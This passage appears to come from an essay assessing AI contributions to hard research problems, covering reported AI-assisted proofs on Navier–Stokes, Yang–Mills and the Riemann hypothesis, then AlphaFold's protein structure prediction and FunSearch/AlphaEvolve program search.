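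Blowup is easy to arrange if any force is allowed. One can choose a flow that blows up, add up the terms for acceleration, momentum, pressure and viscosity, and call the sum the force. Usually this force becomes infinite too. It is hard to find a flow in which the huge terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

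The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether blowup happens. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might help them prove blowup. Their method, as Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon, adds a small, localised ripple to an existing flow, which amplifies the ripple exponentially and is almost unaffected by it. The ripple becomes dominant just before the blowup, and a still finer ripple then grows on top of it. By 2023 the pair had used an infinite cascade of such layers to show blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But each layer needs its own force, and infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million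 Millennium Prize Problems* identifies this as the remaining hurdle.

By OpenAI's account, its staff and models got over the hurdle as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, staff gave groups of AI agents every version of every open Millennium problem, along with some easier problems.
2. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations blow up without any outside force.
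3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the work.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

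On this account, staff contributed no mathematical ideas, but they chose which problem to give the agents and which results to share, much as the head of a research group would. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million each. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done a century of continuous work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars. The company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

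It is harder to say how much of the method the model found itself. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had announced blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They too had built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that Bubeck denied this and said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The agents may instead have drawn on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published method, since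 they could read a stored copy of the internet. Either way, people had devised the strategy, and the model supplied a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The Lean proof makes the theorem trustworthy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's explanation is correct. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked by machine.

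### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper, produced with heavy use of AI, in which they claim blowup with no outside force. If they are right, statement A is false, and they have answered the version of the question that many experts ask, which leaves out the force.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the strategy one of the expected paths. Researchers first use a computer to build an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, meaning that the flow repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Under the equations, if each repetition is half the size of the one before, the fluid moves twice as fast and the pattern takes a quarter of the time. All the repetitions together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 as long as the first, so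 the speed can double infinitely often within a finite time. The researchers must then prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

That step depends on a numerical certificate, which the authors had not released by 25 November, according to Hindustan Times. Until they do, outsiders can follow the rest of the argument but can't verify the calculation. The paper comes with a Lean formalisation, but nobody outside the team had reported checking that its formal statement matches the real problem. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have also written a proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force. That proof is better documented, with a readable paper and a Lean version.

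Since 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder and then rigorously bounded all the errors, most work on blowup has taken the same approach. The unforced result, if it holds up, also takes this approach, whereas the forced one extends a method that few people were working on. In both cases, human mathematicians had developed the method before AI used it to reach the result.

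### The existence half of Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. For mathematicians, the theory exists only if some precisely defined object satisfies the axioms of a quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but the mass gap remains open.

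Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Roughly speaking, Balaban replaced continuous spacetime with a lattice of points, repeatedly averaged over small blocks of it, and tried to control every quantity as the spacing shrank to zero. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle to this programme except its complexity. He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", they would have finished by the 1990s.

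His estimate may not cover everything in the proof. Balaban worked in a finite box, but the official problem requires infinite space. A reader commenting on the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) argued that letting the box grow without limit is another huge step, and that Balaban gave up mainly because he didn't know how to take it. OpenAI appears to claim this step too, although its paper leaves open whether the limit is unique. If the model found its own way to infinite volume, it did more than finish Balaban's work.

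The announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* dates the proof in ordinary language to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October. That five-week gap is much longer than the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code has about a million lines.

The formal statement is also unusually hard to check, because it has to define what a quantum field theory is and what makes one of them Yang–Mills theory. Another reader of the blog warned that someone could satisfy the axioms with a complicated construction of a theory whose particles never interact. Five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages, which OpenAI had not yet published. Their verdict is good evidence that the theorem is the right one, but OpenAI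 chose the five, and the blog's author considers only one of them, Arthur Jaffe, an expert on rigorous constructions of this kind.

The South African physicist George Ellis doubts the result, according to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand grants that AI can carry out long technical arguments, but points out that the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line. None of this is true of quantum gravity, where physicists would first have to choose the right principles.

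### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial exceptions, have real part exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how large the error can be in predicting the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x^θ. For x = 10²⁴, this bound is around 10¹² if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and about 10²¹ with θ = 7/8.

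Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a margin next to real part 1 that thinned as the imaginary part grew. According to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*, one manuscript in OpenAI's October release excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8, and another reaches the weaker bound of 11/12 by a different method. Any fixed bound below 1 is a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had proved one before.

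People may have contributed more to the quasi-Riemann result than to the rest of the release. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists it among the few results that did not come from a single prompt. The 11/12 manuscript draws on techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, and people edited it for readability. Dunn said on 22 October that he believed the manuscript was correct (kwnorton, 2026, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*).

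A related result from the same release shows more clearly how much new mathematics such proofs need, because people have since rewritten it. Landau–Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried for decades to prove that they don't exist, and OpenAI's model found a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify it. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI to try to base the proof on more elementary classical tools, which shortened it to three pages.

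### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The proof Alpöge released on 20 November builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, which requires showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. He constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution, as x³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Differentiation shows how often a zero repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the argument did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

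In a four-page note quoted by thezvi, Alpöge explains how he and Claude divided the work. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas, one of them itself new, that worked in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There, a chain of theta lifts replaces the repeated zeros. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude proposed how long the chain should be. A weighted count of the primes up to X needs about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

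Alpöge's account is probably sincere, but he works for the company that sells Claude and admits that he can't fully judge Claude's part. In a footnote, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also builds partly on work by another company's AI. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement of a Stepanov-type method on 6 October. The decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, followed a day later.

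Alpöge released no readable paper, only the Lean code, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which look after the language and its main library, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. The checks by their communities and by individual mathematicians covered four possible problems:

- **A wrong statement.** The code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already defined it, so Alpöge and Claude did not get to choose the wording.
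- **Hidden assumptions.** The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **A bug in the checker.** Several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect one.
- **Malicious code.** The checkers worked on an inert export, so nothing in the original files could interfere with them.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the joint certification. Sutherland's run of con-leche took a little over three minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Few results in mathematics have such strong evidence of correctness, even though no person had followed the whole argument.

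The theorem needs far less mathematics than the 17 million lines of code suggest. Alpöge said the code was full of garbage, and others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports. The shortest version is 0.4 percent of the original length, although some of the reduction comes from compressing the code rather than simplifying the argument. Alpöge had also mentioned a machine-written explanation of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many newspapers repeated. He later called it a joke and apologised, so it shouldn't count as evidence of the proof's complexity.

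The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from before AI. In any case, an award would have to wait until two years after publication.

Alessandro Maria Masullo was meanwhile working on a different proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced Masullo's manuscript, which is about 940 pages long and has substantial gaps. If Masullo can fill them, one person was close to proving the hypothesis at almost the same time, which would suggest that mathematics as a whole was close to a proof. An incomplete proof is poor evidence of this, because earlier attempts at the hypothesis have also failed because of gaps that looked fixable.

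### Known tools or new theory

Many mathematicians had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new theory. Either Alpöge and Claude built some, or known tools can prove more than experts thought.

Hindustan Times asked several mathematicians this question in the days after the release. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. Buzzard, who helped verify the result, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Keating's first impression was that the full proof, unlike the quasi-Riemann one, does not rely on familiar ideas. Unfamiliar ideas may still be old mathematics, however. Tao's very early impression was that the argument uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, which mathematicians have been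 developing since the 1960s to link number theory with the study of symmetry.

Witten's remark about ten Balabans is the clearest statement of the opposite position, that Yang–Mills existence remained open because the work was long and hardly anyone did it. If he is right, a system that can do a great deal of technical work without tiring would succeed where one person could not. Witten and Keating don't contradict each other, because they were talking about different proofs. Witten doesn't extend his explanation to the mass gap. He sees no earlier work of this kind that would help with it, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". An AI proof of the mass gap in the next year or two would be much better evidence of new ideas than the existence proof is.

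The Landau–Siegel result supports Witten's side. A three-page proof with classical tools can contain little new theory, and experts had failed to find this one for decades. But a short proof can be very hard to find, because many other three-page arguments may look equally promising at the start.

For the Riemann hypothesis itself, the evidence so far suggests a mixture of old and new ideas. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both decades old. A chain of √X lifts that plays the role of repeated zeros seems to be new, and according to Alpöge, so was one of the ideas in the toy setting. This is more original than applying a standard method, but much closer to Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations than to Galois's theory. The 76,000-line version casts some doubt on Tao's early impression, since large parts of the Langlands programme would be unlikely to fit into so little code.

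Specialists can investigate this further because Lean requires every concept in a proof to be defined explicitly. They can list the definitions that appear in a shortened version of the proof but not in Mathlib, then check which of these also have no counterpart in the literature. Those that remain may be new concepts. Whether they are good ones depends on whether mathematicians use them for other problems, which may take years to find out.

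Alpöge thinks that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that its difficulty shows that mathematicians' current framework is inadequate. He expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, he and Claude proved the theorem without the theory that would make it look natural, and that theory is still missing. It would then be a mistake to infer from "this problem calls for a new theory" that nobody can solve it without one. Mathematicians probably make this mistake often, because they remember the theories that solved old problems and can't see the long, ugly proofs that nobody had the patience to find.

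Whether or not the proof contains new theory, it is awkward for the missing-ingredient version of the far-end view, because the Riemann hypothesis was the obvious candidate for a discovery that needs the ingredient. If the proof does contain new theory, a collaboration with AI produced it, and if it doesn't, experts were wrong about the most prominent problem they thought needed new theory. The best reply is that Alpöge supplied the missing ingredient when he chose the toy setting, and Claude did the rest. His account is consistent with this, since he picked the line of attack and brought an idea that was already new.

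Mathematicians also disagree about what a proof is for. Maynard told The New York Times that mathematicians wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, since almost nobody had doubted it. Radziwiłł complains that the proof doesn't answer that question at all, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. He compared the proof to a volume Alpöge had found in a library of all possible books, and wrote that "the work on RH can begin", Hindustan Times reports. They could all agree that the proof is a novel discovery. Explaining it is a separate task, and in the Landau–Siegel case people and AI made good progress on the explanation within a month.

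### What chosen successes can prove

Anyone can run the checker on a machine-checked theorem and read its statement, so it hardly matters that a developer with a commercial interest announced it. A single such proof therefore establishes that AI working with people can make at least some of the discoveries that experts placed among the hardest in mathematics.

The developer's word matters much more for how the proof came about. Lean doesn't record how many prompts people wrote, which failing approaches they stopped, or what the search cost. OpenAI's description of the 10,000 agents and Alpöge's description of Claude are plausible, but both companies used internal models, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Nobody has tested the same version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis without a mathematician, or with one who doesn't know number theory. According to Anthropic, Claude's August paper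 on the primes came out of a failed attempt at the hypothesis. By November, Claude and Alpöge had succeeded together. The later attempt had better models, Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's October methods, so comparing the two attempts can't show which of these mattered most.

Selected successes also reveal little about how often AI fails. In September, OpenAI gave its agents every open Millennium problem, and they used about 170 billion of their 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. But as soon as one problem looked promising, staff moved agents away from the others, so those didn't get full attempts. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to obtain a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This failure is weak evidence that AI can't choose physical principles, since the Navier–Stokes effort used more than 300 times as many tokens.

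The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes started from the Euler solution, the Riemann proof started from methods in OpenAI's October release, and Alpöge worked on both the fluid equations and the Riemann hypothesis. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz called the partnership "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". A few successes by one highly skilled user can show that the AI is capable, but not how well it would perform with an average user.

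## Specialised systems: protein structure prediction and program search

Claude and OpenAI's agents can write letters and debug code, not just prove theorems, so their proofs don't show whether discovery requires such broad ability. Specialised systems are a better test. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve improve computer programs that another program can score. Google DeepMind built all three. AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020 and FunSearch in 2023, when AI could do little professional work on its own.

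### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds that a cell strings together in the order its genes specify. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape is harder than reading the order of the amino acids. Biologists may have to grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them. The work takes months to years for a single protein, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. By then, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino acid order was known. Even in human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure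 prediction for the human proteome*.

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years. There are too many possible shapes to try them all. A chain of 100 links, each with only three possible positions, would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Simulating the physics of folding also takes too much computation, even for proteins of moderate size.

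### How AlphaFold gets from sequences to a shape

Evolution offers a short cut, because related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose two amino acids far apart in the chain touch when it folds, and their opposite charges hold them together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the contact, and a second mutation that reverses the other restores it. Positions that tend to change together across species are therefore probably close in space. AlphaFold 2 uses this information as follows:

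1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, one row per sequence. One of the databases contains 2.2 billion sequences.
2. A neural network, the Evoformer, builds a second table with an entry for each pair of amino acids, which describes how the two are placed relative to each other. The two tables exchange information through 48 blocks of the network.
3. The Evoformer also makes the pairs consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be 12 from C. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to.
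4. A second network starts with all the amino acids at one point, then moves and rotates each of them to fit the table.
5. The system feeds the result back in and repeats the process, for four passes in all. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained a first version of AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. DeepMind then used that version to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new version from scratch on a mixture of these and the archive's structures.

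AlphaFold 3 extends the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes. The system relies less on the table of related sequences, and it produces the structure with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Because it places atoms rather than amino acids, it can handle nearly any molecule. However, it can predict an ordered structure for a part of the protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by training the model partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, in which such parts appear as long loops.

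### What the blind tests found

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains how laboratories tell the organisers about unreleased structures, entrants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. CASP is a cleaner test than most AI benchmarks because nobody can have trained a system on the answers.

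The usual score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow progress from the mid-1990s to 2016, with difficult proteins out of reach throughout, followed by jumps in 2018 and 2020.

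AlphaFold 2 produced the 2020 jump. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 on the summed score CASP uses for its ranking, and the runner-up got 92.1. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so its accuracy was not limited to the contest's proteins.

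Predictions of single proteins have hardly improved since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review the 2024 CASP round and conclude that most predictions probably agree with experiment as closely as the experiments' own errors allow. Predictions of complexes improved enormously in 2022 but little in 2024. CASP (2026) calls this a "performance plateau", and it designed the 2026 round around the areas where AI methods still do badly.

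Chinese researchers won several categories of that round, including antibody complexes, according to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026). Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures. The announcement comes from the winners' own supercomputing centre and gives ranks but no accuracy scores. A team can rank first even if every team does badly, so the ranks don't show whether the plateau is over.

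### Where prediction still fails

For complexes, the 2024 assessors scored how well the predicted contacts between the parts matched the real ones, from 0 to 1. The median was about 0.8, even when they counted only the best prediction for each complex. Antibodies are especially difficult. An antibody and the virus it attacks did not evolve to fit each other over millions of years, so related sequences probably don't help predict where the two touch. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with older physics-based methods and still scored poorly on three of eight such complexes.

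Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and AlphaFold normally predicts the one most likely to appear in the archive. The assessors counted partial successes on five of ten molecules with several distinct shapes, but only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. In another test, entrants had to predict the full range of positions a short flexible link can take. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

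Predictions are worse for RNA than for proteins. When no related structure was available, almost all RNA predictions were poor, and the best AI methods did no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of solved RNA structures. The archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

A method that depends on related sequences has trouble predicting the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid out of 300 leaves the table of related sequences almost the same, so AlphaFold 2 is likely to predict almost the same shape, even if the mutation would stop the real protein from folding. There are exceptions, such as in 2022, when several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two parts of a protein swap places with their counterparts in a second copy of the protein.

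These failures limit what biologists can do with the predictions, but many still use them. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that DeepMind's public database has more than 200 million predictions, and that collaborators have added almost two million confident predictions of complexes. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, and that slightly more acknowledged specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Acknowledgements measure use, but a biologist who looked up a structure might have reached the same result without it. CASP's 2024 round provided more direct evidence of benefit, because computed structures helped an assessor suggest corrections to three experimental ones.

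### The size of the training run

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. One core can perform at most about 62 trillion operations a second, so the run took no more than about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training rarely reaches half of a chip's peak speed, so the run probably used closer to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepMind trained five final models and at least one preliminary one. Six full runs at peak speed would take about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP.

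| Training run | FLOP | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one model at 40% of peak speed | 3 × 10²¹ | 6,700 |
| AlphaFold 2, one model at peak speed | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 2,700 |
| AlphaFold 2, six models at peak speed | 4.5 × 10²² | 440 |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

The table leaves out DeepMind's experiments with earlier designs, which may have taken more computation than the final training. But about 2,700 full AlphaFold 2 training runs at peak speed would be needed to match GPT-4's total, and GPT-4, released in 2023, could not reliably do most professional jobs. AlphaFold 2's training computation is also about ten orders of magnitude below the 10³² effective FLOP at which AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in Davidson's original scenario.

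Other specialised biology models are small too. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* discusses a US order that made developers report models trained on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times what one AlphaFold 2 run used. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as GPT-4 learns from text, use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised protein models. Villalobos and Atanasov collected data on more than 360 biology models and found that training runs grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then much more slowly.

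### Why a hard problem was cheap to compute

AlphaFold's developers did not have to fund most of the work behind it, and its training compute does not measure that work. Scientists had determined roughly 170,000 protein structures over 50 years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. If each took one person six months, that is 85,000 person-years of laboratory work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, likewise says that AlphaFold was built on decades of such experiments and on earlier statistical methods.

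The problem also has a clear score. A program can compare a predicted structure with the real one in a fraction of a second, and training uses that error to adjust the predicted position of every atom. Cotra's argument about slow feedback therefore doesn't apply, even though each structure in the archive took months to determine.

The third advantage is the evolutionary information. DeepMind found that AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that sequences beyond about 100 add little. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences, mostly from microbes in the environment, the mean score fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points.

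The failures support this explanation. AI methods do badly on RNA, which has few solved structures, and on antibody complexes, which lack the evolutionary hints. If computing power or clever design had been the main obstacle, five years of both should have helped more. RNA may also be inherently harder because its parts interact differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

AlphaFold is an odd case for the checkability view, because checking a prediction for a new protein can take months in a laboratory. But predictions could be checked quickly against structures that other researchers had already determined. The view must therefore be amended to count a large archive of past results as a means of quick checking. On the amended view, AI should make discoveries earlier in fields with such archives than in fields without them, even if experiments are equally slow in both.

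Training on the archive also enabled AlphaFold to estimate how accurate its own predictions are. In the 2024 contest, one group generated about 8,000 candidate structures per protein. The candidate with the highest AlphaFold 2 confidence typically scored only about 0.02 below the best one on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That makes it worthwhile to use test-time compute on many attempts. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues selected from 1,000 runs of AlphaFold 3 instead of the usual five.

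### How program search works

AlphaFold needs a large archive of answers, but program search needs none. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, start from the fact that many mathematical problems are hard to solve although a computer can easily score a proposed solution. Their system, FunSearch, runs a loop:

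1. People write a scoring program and the skeleton of a solution, with one function left to improve. The first version of that function can be trivial.
2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in order from worse to better. A language model then writes the next version.
3. The scorer runs the new program. FunSearch discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid answers, and stores the rest with their scores.
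4. The database keeps separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. From time to time FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on one of the others.

The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, and the researchers did not train it further on their problems. They chose a fast version over a better but slower one and took about a million samples. At 300 tokens per sample, that would be 300 million tokens, or about 0.2 percent of what OpenAI's agents later wrote on Navier–Stokes. The results did not depend much on which language model they used, as long as it had learned from enough code.

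AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can rewrite longer programs in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to software that computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. Specialists have established methods for this kind of engineering. FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, a problem that resembles assigning jobs to computers. The same kind of search has therefore worked on both unsolved mathematics and practical optimisation, which fits the checkability view well.

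### Cap sets, matrices and 67 problems

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position. Sums of 3 and 6 also count as zero. In the card game Set, which is the case n = 4, at most 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without containing a valid set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6.

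For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists and around 3^1,600 possibilities to search. FunSearch's skeleton adds lists one at a time, always taking the one with the highest priority that keeps the collection valid. The language model only had to write the function that assigns priorities. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Because its output was a short program rather than just the 512 lists, the researchers could read it, find the pattern and describe the set by hand.

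The researchers also studied the capacity, which is the long-run factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. A set of 512 in eight dimensions corresponds to a factor of about 2.18. FunSearch raised the proven lower limit on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The upper limit is 2.756, so this increase closed less than a thousandth of the gap, but it was a new result on a problem that Tao once called perhaps his favourite open question. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the winning program and used it to construct larger examples.

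AlphaEvolve's most famous result is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Programmers can apply such a method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying it at five levels takes (48/49)⁵, or about 90 percent, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs. But mathematicians already had methods that are faster in theory for enormous matrices, so this too was a small improvement in one case.

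Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which gives a better idea of how often the method works than single records do. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Some of the answers it matched may already be the best possible. In other cases, the language model may have remembered a published construction.

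Such results look far better than the single-digit success rates on Erdős problems, partly because the tasks differ. AlphaEvolve is meant for problems where the goal is to find an object with a good numerical property, such as a constant that is as small as possible. Any improvement counts as a success, and the search can build on a candidate that is only slightly better than the last one. An attempt to settle a conjecture gets no such partial credit. So program search makes discovery look easy partly because it is applied to problems where progress is gradual.

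Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, in some cases using models that anyone can download. The two systems did not have equal budgets, and AlphaEvolve's scores were already public, so they could serve as targets. Even so, the method doesn't seem to depend on having the largest model.

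### Who supplied the scorer and the framing

A sceptic can say that people made these discoveries using AI as a tool, since people chose the problems, wrote the scorers and decided what form a solution should take. If those are the difficult parts of discovery, program search shows only that computers are good at the rest.

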